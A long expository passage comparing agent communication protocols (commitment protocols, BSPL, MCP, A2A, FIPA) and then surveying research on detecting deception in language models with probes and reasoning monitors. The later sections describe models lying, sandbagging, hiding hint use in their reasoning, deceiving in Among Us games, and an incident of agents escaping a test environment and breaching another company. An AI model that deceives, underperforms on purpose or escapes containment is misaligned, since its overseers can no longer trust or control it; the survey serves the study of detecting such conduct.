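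The parties must also pass on news that affects a commitment. Suppose Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob sees a clear sky and concludes that she must come, but Alice is in a basement and doesn't know. Bob has to tell her the sky is clear before he can count on her to come.

Chopra and Singh proved that under these rules, once all messages have arrived and both sides have passed on what they must, the debtor of a commitment concludes that it holds whenever the creditor does. The proof assumes that the network loses no messages and delivers the messages from one agent to another in the order they were sent. It does not cover cheating. If payment has priority, Alice could read Bookie's cancellation, pay anyway and claim that the messages had crossed. To expose her, an auditor would need to know whether the cancellation had reached her before she paid.

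### Protocols based on information

Singh later designed a language called BSPL (Blindingly Simple Protocol Language) for specifying which messages an agent may send. A BSPL protocol doesn't list the permitted orders of messages. It specifies what the sender of each message must already know and what new information the message adds. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023), in *Kiko*, give the example of a purchase with four messages:

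| Message | Sender | Must already know | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a quote | Buyer | Nothing | ID, item |
| Quote | Seller | ID, item | Price |
| Buy | Buyer | ID, item, price | Done |
| Reject | Buyer | ID, price | Done |

The buyer can't send Buy before receiving a quote, because Buy has to include a price and only the seller can supply one. The buyer also can't both buy and reject, because both messages set the value of "done" and a sender may not set a value that it already knows. Each ID identifies one purchase, and every other item of information can have only one value for that ID. If purchase 10 is for a ball, a quote for a hat under the same number is invalid.

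Christie and colleagues built software called Kiko that enforces these rules. It sits between an agent and the network and gives the agent partly completed forms for only the messages the agent may send at that point. The programmer writes code to choose a form and fill in the blanks. If the code tries to send Buy and Reject for the same purchase, Kiko sends neither. Since the rules restrict only what an agent may send, messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order without breaking the protocol.

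*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a more flexible purchase. After a request, the buyer may pay at any time and the seller may ship as soon as it has the necessary details. The payment and the shipment can safely cross because each adds different information. The researchers then introduced a deliberate mistake by making both messages set the value of "paid". Their checking program, Tango, reported the protocol as unsafe because the buyer and the seller could set the same value at the same time.

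The dispute between Bookie and Alice has the same structure. If a cancellation by the seller and a purchase by the buyer both had to set "done", Tango would find the conflict before anyone lost money. BSPL can therefore help a designer notice that a choice is necessary, but the designer still has to make the choice that Chopra and Singh's priority rules require and decide who wins. One option is to let only the seller close the deal.

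BSPL also makes logs easier to check. An auditor can group the messages that the buyer sent and received by ID, then test whether the buyer knew everything it needed to send each of its messages. But the protocol doesn't establish what anyone owes. In the example, "done" only stops the buyer from sending both messages, and nothing in the table obliges a buyer who sends Buy to pay. Designers therefore also need commitments. A tool called Cupid translates definitions of commitments into queries on a database of messages. Such a query could list, for example, every payment that was not followed by a delivery.

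### Missing tools and few users

In their joint paper, Chopra and colleagues blamed themselves for much of the low uptake. Practitioners had no middleware (ready-made software) to track commitments, and no programming interfaces or other tools. Without these, companies continued to describe their dealings as workflows or sequences of messages. Researchers had used commitments to model car insurance claims, foreign exchange transactions and RosettaNet, a set of standards for manufacturers' supply chains. These models tested whether the concepts fitted real business, but they were still some way from software that a company could install.

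The tools came late. In 2025, Chopra, Christie and Singh listed six that were still active. The three that only check or run BSPL protocols were stable. Cupid was in beta, and Azorus, which lets programmers use commitments and BSPL protocols together, was in alpha. Although commitment protocols are more than a decade older than BSPL, researchers had only recently worked out how to combine the two in programming. The same small group had developed most of this software. The group still lacked an account of how to run very large systems, and it called for new standards to attract practitioners.

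Missing tools are probably only part of the explanation, since companies made little use of FIPA's language even though it had JADE. Better tools for commitments might still have helped the few projects that needed to hold other companies' agents to their promises.

Singh describes another obstacle he met in conversations with software engineers. They were used to designing a whole system for one owner, and wanted to force its parts to behave correctly instead of recording what independent parties owed each other. Some also worried that calling a message a commitment would create legal liabilities. Singh found this absurd, since an offer in plain English or XML binds a company just as much. He is right that the label doesn't create the obligation, but it makes a breach easier to prove, so a company that sometimes delivers late might prefer a vaguer message.

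## What do today's agent protocols fix, and what do they leave open?

Today's protocols give agents a standard way to find each other, log in, exchange messages and track a job until it ends. They leave the meaning of most messages to natural language, and they have no field that marks a message as a promise. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a calendar or a database. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Many systems need both, since an agent that accepts a job over A2A may need tools to carry it out. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols.

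### MCP and its tools

A model without tools can only suggest steps and leave the user to open the calendar or create the ticket (Granados, 2026). Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 so that an AI application could take such actions itself. A program called an MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The agent's own software, the client, fetches the list of tools and passes it to the model. When the model chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the server a "tools/call" message and receives a result.

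This is much like the remote procedure call that the investor's program used to get the price of IBM stock. The main difference is that a programmer read the documentation before writing that call, whereas a language model reads a tool's description when it uses the tool. If the description is "last trade on the New York Stock Exchange, in US dollars", the model can work out that 14 is not an offer, but if it is just "gets price", the model has to guess. MCP doesn't require the better description. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), an analysis of agent protocols, MCP's designers deliberately standardised the transport and form of messages but left their meaning largely unspecified, because they wanted a simple protocol that would connect many systems.

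The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. In earlier versions, a client and server began with a handshake to settle the protocol version and the features each supported. The current version removes the handshake and puts this information in every request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to link several calls gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. The project's blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

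An agent uses "tools/call" both to look up a share price and to buy the shares, so the tool's name, its description and any hints from the server have to show whether a call is a question or an order.

### A2A's cards, tasks and artifacts

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). The Agent Network Protocol, a separate project, gives agents decentralised identifiers and lets them negotiate a common format before they start work.

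A2A has four main objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact. The agent card is a file that an agent's owner usually publishes at a fixed path on its website. It lists the agent's name, web address, login methods and skills, and it can name the organisation behind the agent. In KQML, by contrast, a name like joe gave no network address. A message is one turn in a conversation and contains text, files or structured data. If a job needs more than a quick answer, the receiving agent can create a task, which has an identifier and a current state. An artifact is whatever the task produces, such as a report or a booking confirmation.

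The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque, meaning they can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The client sees only the card, the messages, the task's states and the artifacts. If a hotel's agent uses MCP to call its reservation system, the customer's agent doesn't see that call. This suits companies that won't show each other their code. Opacity also means A2A can't sensibly define messages by what the sender believes, as FIPA does.

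A2A's rules therefore govern what the other party can observe, such as the order of messages and the errors an agent returns. For example, a server that streams updates must send the task before any progress updates. Ghumare reports that the Python toolkit for version 1.0 raises an error if a server breaks this rule. The specification does contain mistakes. For example, one passage requires the operation that sends a message to return immediately, while another requires it, by default, to wait until the task has ended or needs input. FIPA's two definitions of request conflicted in a similar way, but a tester can easily see which of A2A's two rules an agent follows.

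### A hotel booking in FIPA-ACL and A2A

Poslad's example of a FIPA message is from a customer's agent seeking a suite from 23 June to 23 September 2012. The A2A version below is modelled on the flight example in the A2A specification, where the client's whole request is the sentence "Book me a flight".

| Information | Poslad's FIPA-ACL message | The same request in A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Speech act | request | No field |
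| Sender | customer@homenet.com | ROLE_USER, which means "the client"; its login details travel outside the message |
| Receiver | hotelier@foo.com | No field; the client uses the web address on the hotel's card |
| Rules of the exchange | FIPA-Request | No field; all tasks share one set of states |
| Notation of the content | FIPA-SL0 | text/plain (optional) |
| Vocabulary | Hotel | No field |
| Content | book-room, with room-size suite, arrival 23-June-2012 and the departure date | "Book me a suite from 23 June to 23 September 2012." |
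| Message identifier | None shown | msg-1 (required) |

FIPA's message is more precise about the act, the action and the dates. But "Hotel" in the vocabulary field is only a label. Without a shared ontology, that label doesn't settle whether the customer may cancel or whether the price includes tax.

An A2A client could send the room size and dates as structured data instead of a sentence. It would then have to guess the field names the hotel's agent uses, because a skill on an A2A card, unlike an MCP tool, has no schema. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to the protocol's fields, a skill has a name, a description, tags, example prompts, login requirements and a list of accepted formats such as plain text or JSON. The hotel can explain in the description that a booking needs an arrival date, but there is no standard field for specifying this formally.

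The client can also specify the format of the answer. In another of the specification's examples, a client asks for its open IT tickets and attaches a schema with two text fields per ticket, a number and a description. The agent replies with a string in that format. The schema specifies the field names but doesn't define "open", so the list might or might not include a ticket that is waiting for the customer's reply.

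Developers can fill such gaps with extensions, which are extra fields under a published web identifier. One company could define a vocabulary for hotels, and another could add a field for the speech act. An agent can make an extension compulsory and reject clients that don't support it. If the extension is optional, an agent that doesn't support the version a client asks for should continue without the extension, which would leave the hotel and the customer with plain text again.

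The hotel's replies compare as follows:

| What happens | FIPA-Request | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's agent acknowledges the request | No separate message | SUBMITTED |
| It agrees to book the room | agree | No state |
| It is working on the booking | No separate message | WORKING |
| It needs more details | No step for this | INPUT_REQUIRED |
| It needs authorisation | No step for this | AUTH_REQUIRED |
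| It declines | refuse | REJECTED |
| It reports success | inform | COMPLETED, with the confirmation as an artifact |
| It reports failure | failure | FAILED |
| The customer calls the booking off | cancel | CANCELED, if the agent can still stop the task |

The remaining A2A state, UNSPECIFIED, means the task's condition is unknown. A2A handles interruptions better than FIPA-Request, in which an agent with a question would have to start another exchange. In the flight example, the agent sets the task to INPUT_REQUIRED and asks where the customer wants to fly from and to. The customer replies "From San Francisco to New York" and includes the task's identifier so that the agent can match the answer to the task.

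### No field for a promise

The role field in an A2A message shows only which way the message is travelling. If the hotel's agent writes "The suite is $200 a night", the customer's agent has to judge from the wording and the conversation whether this is an offer or just a statement of the list price.

Some speech acts are implicit in A2A's structure. A message that starts a task usually works as a request, and a task marked FAILED amounts to an assertion that the job went wrong. On these grounds, Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues at Cisco argue in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) that A2A's task requests, artifacts and status updates already correspond to distinct speech acts. They also print a sample message labelled "A2A/1.0" with a performative field set to "REQUEST", but version 1.0 has no such field. Their argument also doesn't cover messages in the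 middle of a task. A customer who writes "$200 is fine" might be accepting an offer or answering a question about the budget.

The missing "agreed" state matters more. SUBMITTED means the agent has acknowledged the task, and WORKING means it is processing it. Neither commits the agent to finishing. An agent may reject a task on receipt or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed", according to Google Cloud's definition. A hotel's agent could therefore work on a booking for two days, reject it on the morning the guest is due and still follow the protocol.

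The agent could make the promise in words, such as "I will hold the suite until 6 p.m." This is an ordinary commitment with a deadline, which FIPA's `agree` lacked. But the specification forbids developers to rely on messages to deliver critical information. A client that loses its connection may miss a message attached to a status update, and the agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history, so the customer may find no record of the promise there. The specification recommends artifacts for results, so the hotel could put the promise in one, but nothing requires it to.

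### What "completed" means

In A2A, COMPLETED means that the task "has finished successfully". The agent that did the work sets this state, and the protocol has no step for the client or anyone else to confirm it. So COMPLETED is the agent's own report, and it can be wrong. For example, a hotel's agent might misread an error from the reservation system, mark the task as completed and send a confirmation for a room that it never booked.

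How much this matters depends on the task. When an agent translates a letter, the artifact is the translation itself, so the client can read it or have someone else check it. When the task is to book a room, the artifact is only a report of the booking, and the customer has to ask the hotel or go there to confirm it. MCP has the same limit. A tool that transfers money returns only the server's report of the transfer, so a cautious user would check the bank balance.

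FIPA's inform gave no better guarantee. Chopra and Singh's purchase protocol also relied on the seller's own report of delivery, but it defined what the seller owed, so an outsider with evidence from the post office could show a breach. In A2A, an auditor would first have to work out from the conversation what "successfully" meant for that task.

A2A also closes the task at this point, and a client that sends it another message receives an error. If the customer finds the wrong dates in the confirmation, the customer's agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one. The record will then show a completed task and a complaint, but no field will mark the completed task as disputed.

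Developers can build acceptance tests on top of the protocol. For example, Macaroon Network, a marketplace in the online catalogue *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, advertises that every listing has a testable condition for acceptance and that payment goes through only if the condition is met. The protocol neither requires nor describes this feature.

### Who is bound?

A commitment needs a debtor and a creditor, and neither MCP nor A2A has a field for either. A2A comes closest, because its agent card has an optional provider entry with an organisation's name and web address. This entry identifies who provides the agent but doesn't indicate that the organisation will honour the agent's agreements. If a hotel rents its booking agent from a software company, the entry could name either of them.

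The card doesn't commit the provider to much either. The capabilities it lists, which Ghumare calls "a promise, not a wish list", are technical features such as streaming. An agent that doesn't declare support for push notifications must return a specific error when a client asks for them. Skills are closer to what a customer cares about, and Google Cloud's guide describes them as things the agent is "likely to succeed at". An agent that advertises hotel bookings can fail at every one without breaking an A2A rule.

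The message doesn't name the person or company for whom the client acts. The hotel's agent must check the client's credentials, so it will often know which account sent the request, but it may not know which employee wanted the room or whether that employee was allowed to spend the company's money. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, met this problem when they moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant onto A2A. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A carried neither the asker's identity nor enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. They would choose A2A again, because they would otherwise have had to design a separate interface for each agent.

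Other rules, such as a hotel's terms of service or contract law, may make the hotel responsible for its agent's bookings, just as they cover a booking by telephone. A2A leaves this outside the protocol, and separate payment protocols now cover part of it with signed authorisations. Eon's agents all worked for one company, which could settle any dispute internally, but a customer and a hotel would first have to establish who had agreed to what.

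### The criticism of thin envelopes

Fleming and colleagues complain that A2A and MCP standardise a message's envelope but not its meaning. Their example is a request to book a flight to New York next Tuesday. Any agent that follows the protocol can read the message, but "New York" could mean JFK, LaGuardia or Newark. The booking agent can guess and perhaps buy the wrong ticket, refuse the request, or ask for clarification in natural language, which takes extra calls to the model.

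They propose a layer in which the agents first agree on a shared schema. A flight schema would require origin and destination airport codes and a date. The receiving agent checks each item against the schema and asks a formal question about any that is missing or ambiguous. They tested this procedure on general-knowledge questions and flight bookings, using two language models. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests that each model interpreted correctly.

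| Requests and model | Guess | Ask freely if unsure | Check each item against a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| General questions, Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

Most of the improvement on flights came from asking a clarifying question at all, which A2A already allows through INPUT_REQUIRED. The set contained only 57 ambiguous bookings, so the gap between 67% and 72% is three bookings. With the schema's list of possible values hidden, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on ambiguous flights stayed at 72%, because a model can detect that the customer hasn't chosen an airline without a list of airlines. On the general questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, because the model lacked the list of possible readings. The schema did reduce the number of model calls on flights,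 from about three with free questioning to one with the structured check.

The results probably overstate how well both methods of asking work, because a program with access to the right answer replied to every question. Fleming and colleagues also ran each test only once. Their evidence supports a rule that agents should check for missing details before acting. It gives weaker support for a shared vocabulary in everyday bookings, where FIPA's ontologies would have taken the most work to write.

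A schema helps auditors even when the agent interprets a message correctly. Suppose the booking agent works out from earlier messages that the customer means LaGuardia. The log still contains "New York", and if the customer later insists they meant JFK, an auditor has to reconstruct the model's reasoning. With the schema, the log would contain an airport code that the customer's agent had confirmed.

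*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts FIPA, which gave its messages a formal meaning, with MCP and A2A, where the meaning is implicit and resides in the models, where nobody can verify it. The contrast is fair, but it overstates how well FIPA worked in practice. Most developers ignored FIPA's formal meanings, which depended on the agent's beliefs, and outsiders couldn't check those either. Plain English is also easier to use as evidence, because a judge can read "I will hold the suite until 6 p.m." without a manual for a logical notation. Checking a million such sentences is harder, because the program that checks them needs its own language model to interpret them, and that model can also be wrong.

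### Has lightness helped them spread?

Defenders of thin protocols reply that FIPA's full envelope took too much work to fill in. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) lists one advantage of natural language as freeing developers from having to design and share complex protocols and ontologies. It also credits the older languages with machine-readable, verifiable communication, so it treats the change as a trade-off.

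The history of web services supports this reply. They also left meaning to developers, and companies preferred them to FIPA's specifications. Language models strengthen the case because they do much of the reading that programmers once did. But A2A has also had the backing of large companies, which FIPA lacked, so we can't tell from its progress how much its light design contributed.

A2A has many supporters, but how much it is used is less clear. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that the cloud platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built-in support for it. It also claims production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. These claims come from the project itself, and an organisation can back a standard without sending many messages in it. Ghumare adds that about 25,000 users have starred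 the specification on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measures interest rather than use.

Published agent cards are better evidence, because a company normally has to put one online before strangers' agents can find it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* counts 421 providers with a card, advertising 2,667 skills in total. The catalogue covers only providers in its own network, so the true number is probably higher. But Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most of the companies he had examined, though not OpenSea, published a generic card from their documentation host that listed only one skill.

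Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, writes that many frameworks support A2A but usage remains low, and that even the most advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. He instead likes A2A as a way for a person's own software to talk to an agent without depending on one vendor's framework.

If Dougherty is right, A2A is at a stage that FIPA's toolkits also reached, where the software works but few agents use it to communicate with agents run by other organizations. The thin envelope has caused few problems so far, because a team that runs all its own agents can read their code and correct a misunderstanding. It would cause more if hotels' and customers' agents began to deal with each other regularly, since neither side could inspect the other's agent to find out what a message meant.

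## Can the beliefs and intentions of a language model be checked?

A language model's beliefs and intentions can be partly checked, but mostly by the company that runs the model. Researchers can build probes, small programs that read a model's internal state and separate its lies from its honest answers. Probes work well on the kinds of lie in their training data and much worse on others. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often reveals what influenced the answer. A customer's agent that deals with a hotel's agent normally sees neither the internal state nor the reasoning, so the old objection that outsiders cannot check an agent's beliefs and intentions still holds.

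### How a probe works

Singh's tester could read all of Avi's code and still not know whether w = 1 was a belief about the weather. This is somewhat less of a problem with language models. When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which differ systematically between well-known true statements and false ones. The pattern comes from the model's training on text, so a tester can look for it without asking a programmer what the numbers mean.

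Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, followed the usual procedure. They took replies from role-play scenarios, some honest and some deceptive, and used another model's labels to tell them apart. They ran each reply through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and averaged the activations of a middle layer over the reply. This gave a list of numbers, h, for each reply. They then fitted a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that the score

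w · h + b

was high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. The test is whether the score also separates replies that played no part in the fitting.

Most studies report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

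Early results were encouraging. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance at spotting deceptive arguments from models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. Internal states may be even easier to read in today's leading models, which are far more capable, but most published tests use open-weight models of modest size.

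### Unfamiliar lies

Yoo and Skapars tested their role-play probe on three new sets of replies. It scored 0.874 when a simulated trader denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when the trader concealed it in a report, and 0.606 when a model deliberately did badly on a test. Probes they trained on the new replies scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned a pattern that didn't carry over.

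Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found a larger drop in four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they trained probes on replies in which a model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. With full access to the model's layers, the probes averaged 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds absent from their training data. On one new kind, in which a model avoids a correct answer that might be harmful, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lie slightly worse.

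One likely reason is that these probes partly detect the instruction to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best score of 0.992 on a new test built like the training data, in which honest and deceptive replies had identical wording and only the instructions differed. The best score was 0.706 on role-play replies, where the deception was in the content.

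von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined such confusions directly. Three models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and in the role of people who would get them wrong, such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. This produced 8,916 replies. In the easiest test, each reply appears with the instruction that produced it, so a probe can succeed just by recognising the role. In a harder test, the true and false replies both appear under the role-play instruction. Another test sets truth against obedience. The model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, as more truthful than "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Some of the scores for Llama 3.3 70B were:

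| Training data for the probe | Each reply under its own instruction | Both replies under the role-play instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The researchers' own mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

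Nearly all the earlier probes fell far below chance on the last test, apparently because they treated obedience as a sign of honesty. The researchers' training data include questions that the model is instructed to answer wrongly, so obedience no longer implies honesty. Their perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, since they designed the data for it. The score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the probe was trained only on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The researchers expect that other confusions remain undiscovered.

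Even a probe with a good AUROC may be too weak to support an accusation. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) set six detectors to flag 1% of honest answers. The best result for any detector on any of four models was catching 47% of the lies. If an auditor used a detector with those rates on 10,000 messages, of which 100 were lies, it would flag 47 lies and 99 honest messages, so about two out of three accusations would be false.

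### Written reasoning

If a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer, an auditor could read an agent's beliefs and plans in plain English. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they count its reasoning as faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

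Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion and an illicitly obtained answer key. They changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. Across all models, it was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

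The figures depend heavily on the method. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit than in the earlier study. Judging the same replies a second way raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. The second method counted any mention of the professor, while the first tested whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention an opinion without admitting that it followed it.

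Reasoning still reveals far more than the final answer. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained an acknowledgement, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A hotel's agent might likewise write in its reasoning that it is recommending a suite because the hotel wants to fill it. A2A lets the hotel keep that reasoning private and send the customer only the recommendation.

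The written reasoning can also lag behind the model's internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the reasoning of two large models. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could, so the model was in effect still writing out reasoning after its answer was settled. On hard science questions, the written steps looked more like genuine reasoning. An auditor should therefore put more trust in reasoning about problems that the model can't solve immediately.

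### What would make it a belief?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without finding anything that counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for an internal representation of belief. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to have information about. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark a sentence and its negation as both likely. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And it should affect what the model writes. Accuracy or coherence alone isn't enough, because many patterns in a large network will roughly satisfy either one.

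Current probes do best on accuracy, since researchers train them for it. Most do badly on uniformity, as their failures on new kinds of lie show. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues suggests that better training data can help. There is little evidence about use. Yoo and Skapars say they didn't test whether the patterns they found influence the model's behaviour. Al Zami and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. When they altered a model's activations along a direction associated with deceptive roles, the model disclosed a hidden fact less often. This shows that the direction affects behaviour, but on lies about knowledge the direction mostly tracked the wording of the reply.

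Some philosophers think a system can have a belief without representing it internally. When researchers label data for lie detection, they similarly treat whatever a model consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie as its belief. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, asked each question five times under a neutral instruction. This improves on the programmer's comment that Singh mocked, because anyone with the same model can repeat the questions and should get much the same answers.

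But the result depends on the role the model is playing. Llama asserts that the Earth is round when it answers as an assistant and that it is flat when it answers as a flat-earther. von Klinski and colleagues treat the assistant's view as the model's belief, on the grounds that falsehoods harm users whatever role the model is playing. This works for the shape of the Earth, but the assistant has no view on whether a particular hotel has a suite free tonight. The hotel's agent gets that information from its instructions or the reservation system. *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that telling a language model a new fact affects only the current conversation. To find out what the agent believed when it confirmed the booking, a tester would have to give the same model the same information again.

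Uncertainty about beliefs also makes the probes hard to test. A researcher can't measure how many lies a detector catches without knowing which replies are lies, and that depends on what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), found that many models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly contradict, which makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. They built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs. According to Al Zami and colleagues, probes did much worse on these models, while a judge that read the reasoning continued to do well. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the researchers had used the same kind of text to verify the beliefs.

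Intentions are harder to check than beliefs. These studies tested claims about facts, the model's past actions or the model itself, and none tested whether a model that promises something intends to do it. Boppana and colleagues came closest, with probes that predicted an answer the model was about to give. A hotel's agent that agrees on Monday to hold a room until Friday may process thousands of other messages in between, and may run on a newer model by Friday, so probing it on Monday would reveal little about what it will do.

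### Access in an open system

Most probes need a model's activations, and the other party to a deal almost never has them. Goyal and colleagues explain that companies also resist giving them to auditors, because access can expose trade secrets and private data. They describe an investigation conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An auditor investigating a less serious failure, such as a missed hotel booking, is unlikely to get more access.

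Partial access might be easier to negotiate. Goyal and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit for detecting familiar lies came from the layer closest to the output. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with that layer scored 0.92, slightly higher than a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. A company could therefore disclose a small part of the model's state for a disputed message, though the auditor would still need to confirm that the data belonged to that message. In a separate experiment with small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell when a developer had substituted the response to a different input. The auditor did no better than chance with the prediction alone, and access to every layer raised the average AUROC to only about 0.7.

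Without access to the model's internals, an auditor has only the text, which sometimes can't show even in principle whether the model is lying. Al Zami and colleagues studied 190 replies in which Llama wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." The sentence was a lie in 78 of them and honest in the other 112. To tell such replies apart, they built a probe by contrasting a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

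Detectors that work from text can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether it is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where they tested a detector on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It caught 89% of cases when the texts came from different models but only 2% when they all came from the same one. In a marketplace, a detector like this might accuse every agent that runs on a particular model.

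### Sorting messages by speech act

An outsider can at least try to identify what kind of speech act each message performs. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with agents playing *Among Us*, a game in which most players are crewmates with tasks to finish and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. The 1,100 games each had four to eight agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the agents' 34,882 usable statements from the meetings into Searle's five classes.

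It classified 98% as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Impostors made more assertions than crewmates, but these were still only 1.7% of what they said, against 0.5% for crewmates. Nobody made a declaration. Gemini also sorted deceptive statements by type:

| Type of deception | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." | 91.2% |
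| Falsification | "I was in Medbay the whole time", from an agent that had been elsewhere | 2.2% |
| Concealment | "I finished my tasks quickly", with no mention of a killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Missing or unclassifiable | An incomplete sentence | 6.0% |

The speech act labels are not very reliable. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 statements agreed on 72% of them, and Gemini agreed with the human labels at the same rate. When Milkowski and Weninger ran Gemini three times on the full set, it gave the same label all three times for only 40.9% of statements. This is hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 98% directives. If every run had labelled 98% of statements as directives, at least 94% would have received the same label each time, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer statements as directives. The deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% identical across the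 three runs.

More reliable labels still wouldn't establish sincerity. The game's log records where every agent was, so anyone can use it to expose the false alibi about Medbay, whatever the agent believed. An auditor can't check the vague remark about Storage this way, and an innocent crewmate could have said the same thing. Since evasion was far more common than outright lying, an auditor who looked only for false statements would miss most of what the researchers counted as deception. Milkowski and Weninger concede that their classifier may not capture the full nuance of what an agent meant to do with its words.

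### Is natural language enough?

Some researchers would spare the auditor this guesswork by having agents label their own messages. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers of language-model agents rely too much on free text and have neglected decades of work on agent communication. Michael Wooldridge, who defined the conformance problem in 1999, is a co-author. The paper objects that natural language is ambiguous and takes a lot of resources to generate and store. "A car is coming" can be information, a warning or an order to move. The paper says such ambiguities cause failures that developers find hard to inspect, fix and prevent.

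They recommend natural language for opening an exchange and handling errors, and structured messages for anything routine. For example, if one agent sends another a file and asks for a summary, the file should be sent in a structured format and the request should have an explicit performative. They cite KQML as a model but don't return to the problem of checking what its messages mean. A performative would tell the receiver whether "a car is coming" is a warning, but not whether the sender believed there was a car, so their argument supports the old labels better than the old definitions.

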